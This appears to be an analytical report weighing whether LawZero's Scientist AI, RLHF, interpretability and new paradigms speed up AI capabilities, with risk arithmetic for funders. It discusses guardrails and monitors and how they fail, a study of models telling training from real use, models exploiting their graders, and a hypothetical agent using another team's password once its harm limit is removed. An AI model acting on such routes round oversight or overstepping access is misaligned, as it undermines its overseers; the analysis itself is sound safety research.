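Until recently, according to Wiblin, the biggest practical objection was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. By April 2026 Bengio was working on an agent with the Predictor at its core. For each possible action, the agent would ask how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. A simple version of the rule is:

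Choose the action a with the highest Q(goal | x, do(a)), among those with Q(harm | x, do(a)) ≤ t.

Here do(a) means that the agent takes action a, and t is the highest acceptable risk of harm, which Bengio says society should decide. Suppose a company asks the agent to get its website working again by 9 a.m.:

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 60% | 0.1% |
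| Install an untested update | 80% | 2% |
| Log in with another team's password | 95% | 30% |

With a limit of 1%, the agent restarts the server. If someone deletes the limit, it uses the password.

As with LeCun's planner, searching for the best action makes errors more likely to matter. If the agent considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of passing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail can withstand an agent trained separately to defeat it. He would train both together, as one network that answers two kinds of question, and limit how far training can push the agent towards actions whose harm the guardrail can't judge reliably.

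He also said that the mathematics behind the Predictor can provide the same kind of guarantee for the agent, but the July safety case doesn't contain a proof of this. LawZero's press release for the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agents as a direction of current research.

### What a developer could take

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a language model in two ways, which depend on the generator and the estimator but not on the guardrail. He hopes it will reason better because the estimator would check each step. He also expects it to handle unfamiliar situations better if it learns causes, such as physical laws, that stay the same when circumstances change.

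The guardrail is as separable as LeCun's. It is easy to drop because it sits in the scaffold, and the Predictor gives the same probabilities without it. A company that dropped it would get answers to questions it used to block and save the computing needed to check for harm each time. Bengio acknowledges that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove it.

Consequence invariance is a rule about training, so dropping it could change the Predictor. LawZero claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because the same honesty serves both. If so, a company that broke the rule should lose accuracy, as happened in the shortage example, where the company kept a version that gave the wrong probability.

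In other cases, breaking the rule would probably improve accuracy. Weather forecasts don't change the weather, so a company that kept whichever version predicted best after release would usually get a better forecaster. Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor that gives every statement the same probability is consequence-invariant.

A company could also train the Predictor by LawZero's rules, then train a copy with rewards for finishing tasks. The copy might become worse at estimating probabilities, but customers who wanted finished software might not mind, and the company would still have the original for forecasting. Developers already train language models in two similar stages. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove, but they don't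 show that this training would make the system less capable.

The company might also be able to use the Predictor as a language model. To continue "The capital of France is", a program would get the Predictor's probability that the next word is "Paris", then "Lyon" and so on, and use those probabilities to choose a word. Bengio and colleagues describe a method like this to argue that their design needn't lose any of a language model's abilities, though they haven't tested it. If they are right, a better Predictor could also be a better starting point for the usual reward training.

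The estimator could also help train ordinary language models. Proof checkers supply rewards for mathematics and programming, but they can't grade medical advice or a business plan. An estimator could grade these if it gave reliable probabilities in those areas. Fornasiere and colleagues note that AI developers have long made systems more capable by pairing a component that proposes with one that evaluates. But a language model trained this way could learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes, and become more persuasive without becoming more honest. Using the estimator for training may be the design's largest capabilities externality, because so much paid work has no automatic check.

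Contextualisation is the part most likely to add some safety. A developer who labels text by source only to make a language model better informed might still get a model that imitates less of the lying and power-seeking in the text. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that models are more likely to reproduce bad behaviour after training on text that mentions it. But the labels wouldn't prevent later reward training from creating new goals.

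### Objections and replies

Critics object that anyone can turn an oracle into an agent by asking it which action would reach a goal. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues agreed that a user could do this, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what to do, carrying out the advice and reporting the results. They suggested having another copy of the system screen questions and answers, and said laws would be needed too. Fornasiere and colleagues would also block questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.

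These controls could work for members of the public who use the system through a company's servers, but they don't bind the company itself. And the agent Bengio now wants to build depends on asking the Predictor what to do.

Another objection is that there is no clear line between an agent and a predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that agency is a matter of degree, and say it depends on what a system can do, how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They want a system that is highly intelligent but has few ways to act and almost no preferences. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even the guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", because it tries to prevent harm by deciding whether to release an answer. LawZero's solution is to keep such decisions in scaffold code that people can read.

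The mathematical definition of consequence invariance leaves a gap here. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with the Predictor's forecasts affecting which way it goes. Their definition allows a Predictor to steer the number towards 0, but not towards 5 from both sides, because it would then have to pull just as strongly towards −5.

Bengio answers the objection that Scientist AI may arrive too late by saying that LawZero will have something to offer at each stage, starting with a rough guardrail that lacks the mathematical guarantee. He also argues that it would be irrational not to try when so much is at stake. In April 2026 he said that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering, and that LawZero was negotiating with governments for much more money than philanthropists had given it.

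The guardrail could also be late. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep improving it as frontier models improve. Wiblin thought even a less intelligent guardrail would have some value as an independent judge, since Anthropic seemed to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself.

### Proposed experiments and results so far

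Besides comparing small models trained from scratch, LawZero plans to fine-tune an existing model on contextualised data, using Scientist AI's training objective, and measure how deception and ability change as fine-tuning continues. Fine-tuning costs much less, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to training from scratch.

Measuring a model's capabilities has already proved difficult. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open-weight models LawZero tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that earlier training had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training therefore wouldn't necessarily mean a model had become less capable.

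In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay the same when researchers reword or translate a question. They also suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores. This search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

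They report no experimental results. In late November 2026, the experimental paper on LawZero's research page concerned ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often perfectly. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model might use such clues to distinguish training from real use. These results support Bengio's worries about language models but don't show that Scientist AI would work better.

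Neither of LawZero's planned comparisons would test whether the Predictor's capabilities can be separated from its safety. A funder could ask LawZero to train a small Predictor and an ordinary model of the same size with rewards on the same software tasks, then compare the results. If the Predictor did better, developers would have a reason to use it and abandon consequence invariance. If its advantage disappeared as its probabilities became less accurate, the safety would be harder to remove than the design suggests.

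## Whether developers would have got there anyway

LawZero's comparisons could show what developers would gain from Scientist AI, but not how long they would have gone without it otherwise. A useful component does harm only if the project makes it arrive earlier. Someone deciding whether to support the project therefore has to estimate how much earlier that would be, and past safety research gives some idea of how large the speed-up can be.

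### How to make the estimate

The easiest way to start is to take one component and look for other people who might produce it. Suppose a safety group invents a way for models to keep learning after release. Five other teams are working on the problem, and each has about a 10% chance per year of finding something as good. Together they have a 41% chance each year (1 − 0.9⁵), so without the safety group, one of them would have found an equivalent in about two years on average. With only one other team, it would have taken nearly ten years on average.

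The speed-up is smaller if developers can't use the component yet. If it needs chips that won't exist for 18 months, and someone else would have invented it in two years, developers gain only six months.

In a crowded field, a donor usually adds a little to work that would go on anyway. If a donor adds 5% to the spending on a problem that would otherwise take ten years to solve, the solution comes about six months sooner, assuming progress is proportional to spending. If progress instead grows with the square root of spending, because extra teams partly repeat each other's work, the solution comes about three months sooner. Most donors to world-model research would add far less than 5%.

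Nobody knows how likely another team is to succeed, but publication dates give some evidence. If three groups published similar results within a few months, none of them brought the idea forward by much. This inference holds only if the groups are independent, and in a small field they often share staff or got the idea from the same person.

### How human feedback became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to train chatbots. Paul Christiano, who developed it at OpenAI, first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions and train it to favour the ones they rated highly. He expected this to have problems when people could no longer judge the consequences, and wanted researchers to work on that. But most people he talked to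 before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train on at all.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a practical amount of feedback was enough. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices with the formula

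P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 50%, and if R₁ is higher by 1, it is 73%. The robot then practised to earn as much predicted reward as possible, while people compared more clips. It learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, though nobody knew how to write a reward for one by hand.

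Christiano and colleagues hoped that communicating people's real objectives would help with misalignment. They also had a capabilities aim, writing that handling goals which are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Others had published on learning from human ratings or rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano's team followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. The team's main contribution was to make it work with large neural networks on harder tasks.

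Christiano tried the method on language models in mid-2017, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first such project in 2019.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked its outputs to train a reward model. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. For its customers' tasks, OpenAI could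 now get more from this kind of training than from building a bigger model.

InstructGPT's safety gains over GPT-3 were mixed. It made up information about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text. It was less toxic when asked to be respectful but much more toxic when asked to be toxic, and it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

Without RLHF, developers could still have had a usable model that followed instructions by 2022, but a noticeably worse one. Ouyang and colleagues found that a well-written prompt improved GPT-3's answers, training it to imitate contractors' examples improved them further, and reinforcement learning improved them again. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a good prompt in 71%. Other researchers had published two collections of instruction-following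 tasks, FLAN and T0, in 2021. GPT-3 models trained on these did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, though contractors preferred InstructGPT to them nearly 80% of the time.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used InstructGPT's methods, adding conversations to the training data (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying model came from a newer series, GPT-3.5, and had finished training early that year.

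### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his work by arguing that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious safety proposals use the same machinery. He thought imitation worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He also thought holding RLHF back could have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then increase spending more abruptly. In a footnote added much later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, or brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

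Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he credited RLHF with most of its success. He doubted that others would soon have done the same. Among companies focused on capabilities, he said, only Anthropic had also built the necessary training system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

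Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy for the public to use and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He expected them to notice by the time GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, but its reception can't show how people would have reacted if they had never used ChatGPT.

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates moved closer together as they argued. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards general AI and because ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect,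 so his estimate implies that RLHF sped up powerful AI by at least four to eight weeks, before allowing for the possibility that someone else would have developed it.

Habryka said RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but OpenAI's announcement shows that the underlying model had changed too. He also said the two releases were a year and a half apart. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which supports his argument that the step wasn't inevitable.

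RLHF's advantage over imitation is harder to estimate. Christiano pointed to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters noted that the models might also have had different pre-training data.

Habryka thought Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, showed that a chatbot trained without RLHF would behave too badly to sell. But he based his account of its training on another commenter's guesses, and someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. A fair test would train the same base model with and without RLHF, using the same budget for human data. It would compare the worst answers as well as the average ones, because a company may refuse to release a chatbot that is usually good but occasionally abusive.

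No experiment can show what people would have done in 2022. Christiano was confident that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something as good. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams with no link to Christiano's, but those are hard to find. DeepMind, for example, employed three of the six researchers on the 2017 paper, and Irving later moved there.

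A speed-up of weeks or a few months is more believable than one of years, because the idea was old and weaker substitutes already existed. But starting early did less for safety than Christiano hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

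### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its outputs. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After "A B A", for example, they predict "B".

Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) used this idea to improve state space models, an alternative to the standard language-model architecture. Standard models use attention, which compares each word with all the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. A state space model updates a running summary instead, which takes less computation for long texts. To find out why state space models were worse at language, the researchers tested small versions on a task based on induction heads, in which the model had to recall the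 symbol that followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The researchers concluded that these designs had trouble remembering what followed an event and comparing symbols across a sequence. They built a layer, H3, that could do both, and it scored 100%.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* notes that the researchers behind Hyena, a successor to H3, also credited work on induction heads. The study's author doubted that either model would bring powerful AI much closer. A commenter replied that no capability advance inspired by interpretability had yet lasted as models grew, but H3 was then less than a year old. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts H3 among interpretability's real successes. He also says that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe, and that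 most safety gains seem to have come from testing behaviour and adjusting training.

So capabilities researchers got something useful from interpretability before safety researchers got what they wanted. But the research on induction heads probably sped them up only a little, because the H3 team also used an older memory test, associative recall, which exposed similar weaknesses. Anyone trying to make state space models competitive had good reason to run tests like these.

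### Safety scores that rise with capability

Developers would get some safety improvements anyway by making models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the pattern that explained most of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order, with more capable models scoring as less safe.

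| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
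| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A project that aims to raise one of those scores may add little safety beyond what larger models would have brought anyway, and its methods may be useful for capabilities. The correlations can't prove this about a particular method, since they compare different models rather than the same model with and without the method.

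Scientist AI is supposed to give reliable probabilities, so it matters how their reliability is measured. A system that gives every statement a 50% chance and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A system that gives each answer a 90% chance and is right 80% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better Brier score, which is the average squared error (0.17 against 0.25, where lower is better). Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20. If LawZero reported a better Brier score, the reason might be that it had built a more capable system, not a better calibrated one.

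Later work makes the "about half" figure look less settled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour by agents, average accuracy on safe and unsafe cases correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but the share of safe cases that models correctly recognised correlated with it at only 0.16. The researchers also saw an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks with seven models, but it disappeared with 18.

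*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. But it measured capability by users' votes in a chatbot contest that Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark. A funder should ask how strongly the project's own main measure correlates with capability across many recent models, instead of assuming that anything called a safety benchmark measures something separate from capability.

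### How soon another paradigm would arrive

RLHF and H3 improved an existing paradigm. A successful replacement for language models could bring capabilities forward by much longer. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, how soon one as important as the language model should be expected. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form,

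Chance of lasting at least t more years = A / (A + t)

where A is its present age. Alexander dates language models to 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind them. With A = 9, the chance that no equally important paradigm has appeared falls to 75% after three years and 50% after nine. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within 16.

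He argues that growth in the number of researchers has kept the time between advances roughly constant, even if the easy discoveries are gone. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks they spent most of that time building up computing power, which they already have for the next paradigm.

The rule uses no information about current research. If nothing has appeared by 2029, it will predict a wait of another 12 years, even if several teams are close to success. The prediction also depends on which discovery the wait is measured from. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between 1967 and 2010, so someone applying the rule in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years for modern deep learning, which arrived the next year. Alexander calls his estimate a useful upper bound because AI research is growing so fast, but the formula leaves a 25% chance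 of waiting more than 27 years.

If a team could finish a new paradigm in 2029, Alexander's rule gives a 75% chance that nobody else would have produced an equally important one by then, and a 50% chance that the wait after 2029 would be longer than 12 years. The team might therefore bring the paradigm's capabilities forward by a decade, so a funder shouldn't assume the speed-up would be as small as RLHF's.

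Alexander also gives a reason to expect a much smaller effect. He thinks frontier laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. If several of those proposals would work, adding another would save a few months at most. The decade-long estimate makes sense only for an idea that nobody else is likely to have ready.

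### When AI systems do the research

Alexander expects progress to speed up further once AI systems contribute to research, which would shorten the wait for independent discovery. Suppose other teams need ten years at today's pace, but after two years AI makes their work five times as fast. The remaining eight years of work would then take 1.6 years, so they would finish in 3.6 years. A safety project that spared them two years of that remaining work would bring the result forward by less than five months.

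Such estimates can quickly become outdated, as they have in formal mathematics. Buzzard had allowed five years to formalise part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Claude formalised the whole theorem in 11 days. ARIA had already cancelled its machine-learning grant because frontier models were progressing so rapidly.

AI may speed up other research much less. A proof checker gives an answer at once, but someone testing a new paradigm may have to wait weeks for a large training run or a robot experiment. AI systems that do research also work on the problems people give them, and laboratories satisfied with language models may not ask for a replacement. A funder should assume a faster pace only for the stages AI can speed up.

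A short speed-up can also matter more when progress is fast. If AI research is moving five times as fast as it does today, a developer that gets a component five months early gains about two years of research progress at today's pace.

### Different estimates for the safe part and the useful part

The useful part of a design usually has many potential inventors because companies can sell it, while the safe part may have very few. If companies would have built the earlier example's memory module within a year but its approval rule only after ten, a group that releases both today brings the memory module forward by at most a year and the approval rule by ten. This difference favours the project if developers use the rule, but a single estimate of how much sooner the whole design arrives would hide it.

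Byrnes describes the same imbalance in brain research, so an extra researcher would probably make more difference by studying social motives than by studying learning. In the discussion of H3, a commenter similarly advised interpretability researchers to study what models value, because open-ended research into how models work is more likely to help capabilities.

Any company that wants its models to reason better has a reason to build something like Scientist AI's estimator. Few have a reason to adopt consequence invariance, because it would stop them from training on the results of a model's actions. LawZero may therefore bring the estimator forward by only months, but consequence invariance by many years.

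AI systems that do research could widen this gap if companies mostly assign them to the useful part. Governments or donors could narrow it by paying for the same systems to work on safety. But companies may not want a safety component that nobody else would have built, so building it ten years sooner helps only if someone adopts it or a law requires it.

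## Working out whether the bet lowers risk

A safer paradigm would do a lot of good if it replaced language models, and some harm if developers only took useful components from it. A funder can use the formula below to weigh these outcomes by how likely they are. Its inputs are all guesses, but it shows which guesses matter and how far one of them would have to move to change the decision.

### A small model of the bet

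The inputs are:

- s, the chance that the researchers get their design to work;
- a, the chance that it then replaces language models;
- b, the chance that developers instead absorb parts of it into language models;
- r0, the risk of catastrophe if developers carry on with language models alone;
- rR, the risk if the new design replaces them;
- rH, the risk if developers build a hybrid from language models and the absorbed parts.

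If the project fails, or if it works and everyone ignores it, the risk stays at r0. A second frontier that keeps supplying new parts counts as absorption with a higher rH. The change in risk is then

Change = s × [a(rR − r0) + b(rH − r0)]

Suppose s is 10%, b is 50%, r0 is 20%, rR is 8% and rH is 23%. If the chance of replacement is 5%, the bet changes risk by 0.1 × (0.05 × −12 + 0.5 × 3), a rise of 0.09 percentage points. If it is 20%, the change is 0.1 × (0.2 × −12 + 0.5 × 3), a fall of 0.09 points.

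A change of 0.09 percentage points is about one chance in 1,100. For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, that chance of preventing it could justify a large grant, and the same chance of causing it is a strong reason to refuse one.

The good and the harm cancel when a(r0 − rR) = b(rH − r0), which gives the break-even ratio:

a / b = (rH − r0) / (r0 − rR) = 3 / 12 = 1/4

On these numbers, the bet lowers risk only if replacement is more than a quarter as likely as absorption. If the probability of absorption, b, is 50%, the probability of replacement, a, has to be above 12.5%.

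The chance of technical success, s, affects the size of the change in risk but not its direction, because s isn't in the ratio. If the bet raises risk, a more competent team raises it further. Anyone who thinks a project can't do much harm because it probably won't work should also expect it to do little good.

This is true only if a failed project produces nothing useful, which Bostrom doubted in the case of brain emulation. If f is the chance that developers absorb partial results from a failed project, the formula needs an extra term, (1 − s) × f × (rH − r0). With f at 5%, this adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 3, or 0.135 points. The project with a 20% chance of replacement would then raise risk by 0.045 points instead of lowering it by 0.09. Failure is nine times as likely as success here, so a value of f just above 3% cancels the benefit.

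### What a month of acceleration costs

The 3-point rise under the hybrid can come from speed, from design, or from both:

rH − r0 = m × v + d

Here m is the number of months by which the absorbed parts bring dangerous capabilities forward, v is the risk that each lost month adds, and d is any change in risk from how safe the system is once it exists. Losing four months at 0.5 points each, plus 1 point for a less safe design, would add 3 points of risk. A guardrail should have a negative d, but a module that lets a model keep learning after release might have a positive one, because developers could rely less on tests they ran beforehand.

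The quantity v is how much lower the total risk would be if developers reached dangerous capabilities one month later. It is easy to confuse with the monthly hazard, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens during a particular month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create at, for example, 1% a month. That 1% is a monthly hazard, and a high monthly hazard doesn't imply a high v.

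Gan divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard comes from a model that already exists, and it builds up every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Going slower adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard. Delay therefore lowers risk only if safety researchers use the time to learn something that protects later models. If they learn nothing, a faster route would be safer. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

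*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative value for v. In its example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. At that pace, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which lowers the 75% by about 2 percentage points. If every hazard is scaled down by the same factor so that the total risk is 20%, a month of delay lowers the risk by about 1 point. A component that brought the hybrid forward by three months would then account for the whole 3-point rise, even if the hybrid's design were no less safe.

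The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as assumptions. They apply to a period when AI already does most of the programming, and a month lost before then may matter less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that acceleration usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. But they consider acceleration that affects all sectors equally. A memory module that speeds up language models more than it speeds up the research that makes them safe doesn't fit that description.

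Some of the lost time may also be regained later. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better language-model agents would delay later progress by half a day, because developers would already have used up the easy improvements. He also guessed that an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the half day regained would make up for the day lost. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days regained, which would put the net effect between a loss of one day and a gain equivalent to 0.8 days.

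On this view, m × v could be close to zero for a component that others would soon have found. An idea that nobody else was close to finding gives back much less time, because it doesn't use up improvements that developers were going to make anyway.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

The 3-point figure also holds only if developers would have had nothing similar without the project. If 80% of the harm would have happened anyway, the project adds only 0.6 points. With a 5% chance of replacement, the change becomes 0.1 × (0.05 × −12 + 0.5 × 0.6), so risk falls by 0.03 points instead of rising by 0.09. The break-even ratio drops from 1/4 to 1/20.

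An 80% discount is plausible for proof checkers and video encoders, which many teams were already developing. It would be far too large for the cortex's learning algorithm if Byrnes is right that nobody has found it yet.

Supporters of a project also have to discount its benefits by what other researchers would have achieved without it. If others would have achieved half of the good that replacement does, the 12-point benefit shrinks to 6 and the 0.03-point fall in risk becomes zero. The discount on the benefit should usually be smaller than the discount on the harm, since few other people are working on the safe parts, but it is rarely zero.

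### A safer hybrid, or a more dangerous replacement

Absorption lowers risk if developers take a part that makes language models safer. Suppose they add a good guardrail and rH falls to 18%. With a 5% chance of replacement, the project then lowers risk by 0.16 points, 0.10 of which come from absorption. The project has no break-even ratio to meet, and it would be worth having even if replacement were impossible.

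Companies may cancel part of that gain by going faster. In Gan's model of the three competing companies, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if they kept to the same pace. But each month of delay now benefits them less, so they speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%. With larger productivity improvements, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. If developers canceled 30% of the guardrail's benefit this way, rH would be 18.6% and the project would lower risk by 0.13 points.

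Replacement can also be the harmful outcome, as Byrnes expects with brain-like AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* he complains that campaigns against language models help the researchers he considers most dangerous, who have taken up the campaigners' message and want to replace language models with something more powerful. If rR is 30%, a higher chance of replacement makes the bet worse, and the bet could lower risk only through a safer hybrid.

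The table puts these cases together, with s at 10%, b at 50% and r0 at 20% throughout.

| Assumption | a | rR | rH | Change in risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement unlikely | 5% | 8% | 23% | +0.09 |
| Replacement more likely | 20% | 8% | 23% | −0.09 |
| Replacement unlikely, but 80% of the hybrid's harm would have happened anyway | 5% | 8% | 20.6% | −0.03 |
| Hybrid safer than language models alone | 5% | 8% | 18% | −0.16 |
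| Safer hybrid, but developers speed up | 5% | 8% | 18.6% | −0.13 |
| New paradigm more dangerous than language models | 20% | 30% | 23% | +0.35 |

The sign depends on a, rH and which paradigm is safer. Informed people disagree about all three, so two people could use the formula correctly and reach opposite decisions.

### The same arithmetic in favour of language models

*When capabilities work is the safe bet* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to argue for making language models more capable. It starts from the belief that language models are unusually easy to align, and divides possible futures by whether the first superintelligence is based on one. It then imagines a genius who can make any one thing 10% more or less likely than it is now.

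If the genius works on language-model safety, the chance of doom falls by 1 percentage point. Making language models more capable lowers it by almost 3 points more, because the more dangerous kind of AI is then less likely to arrive first. The post's "Steven Byrnes route", presumably making the other kind of AI safer, lowers it by a further point.

The conclusion depends heavily on the opening belief, as other invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 60% chance that language models get to superintelligence first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if they do and a 50% risk if something else does. The overall risk is then 32%. Raising the 60% by a tenth, to 66%, lowers the overall risk to 30.2%, while cutting the risk from language models by a tenth, to 18%, lowers it to 30.8%. But if the risk from the other kind of AI is 8% instead of 50%, raising the chance that language models get there first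 from 60% to 66% increases the overall risk from 15.2% to 15.9%.

The post's author says that the numbers "shouldn't be taken seriously" and that the 10% figure is arbitrary. Some things are much harder to change than others. One more person working on language models might hardly affect whether they get there first, because so many people already work on them, and making other kinds of AI safe might be so hard that any effort is wasted. The author claims only that capabilities work can be rational for someone who cares about safety and believes that language models are the safer kind.

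This calculation has no separate category for hybrids. A language model that has absorbed a brain-like learner would presumably still count as a language model, but the belief that language models are easy to align may not hold for it.

Christiano argued that, at a given level of capability, people are safer relying more on agents built around language models and less on larger models. Such an agent breaks a job into steps that people can read, and a better agent can do the same job with a smaller model. He thought smaller models were less likely to deceive their developers and easier to oversee.

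A reader asked which less safe approach these agents were meant to replace, since no other approach looked nearly as easy. Christiano answered that a small shift towards better agents and smaller models, with capability held fixed, would make the world safer. Oliver Habryka objected that developers would probably get better agents by training them on whole tasks, which produces systems that are hard to audit. Wiblin said models needed extra training before they could act usefully, and that training is closer to what Habryka expected.

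Christiano's comparison holds capability fixed, so it is only about d. Better agents also make each level of capability arrive sooner, so m × v still has to be counted. Christiano took this into account and tentatively guessed that improving agents was good on balance. But he said he would hesitate to speed up their development on purpose, and strongly discouraged others from trying to, because capabilities researchers were already going to make the same improvements.

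### An earlier way of assessing side effects

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, went through 29 directions for AI research. For each, they described how the work could help prevent human extinction and what might go wrong. They didn't exclude directions with harmful side effects, because that would have left them with "a very empty document".

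They list four side effects that could follow from any method of getting an AI system to do what one person wants:

- Competing developers may become more willing to release powerful systems, because they have a way to control them.
- People may depend on the systems so much that they lose abilities of their own.
- A method that works on weak systems may give false confidence about strong ones.
- Developers may spread the systems widely before anyone understands what happens when many of them interact.

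Some of Critch and Krueger's assessments apply directly to the alternatives to language models. Tools for understanding how an AI system works might let engineers build more complicated systems than they otherwise could, and then fail on the most powerful ones. Critch and Krueger have the same worry about systems that report well-calibrated confidence, which is what LawZero wants from its estimator, and they add that such reports may be hardest to get from a system capable of planning to deceive its assessors. If developers can run every formal verification check while they design a system, they may fix only the faults that the checks detect.

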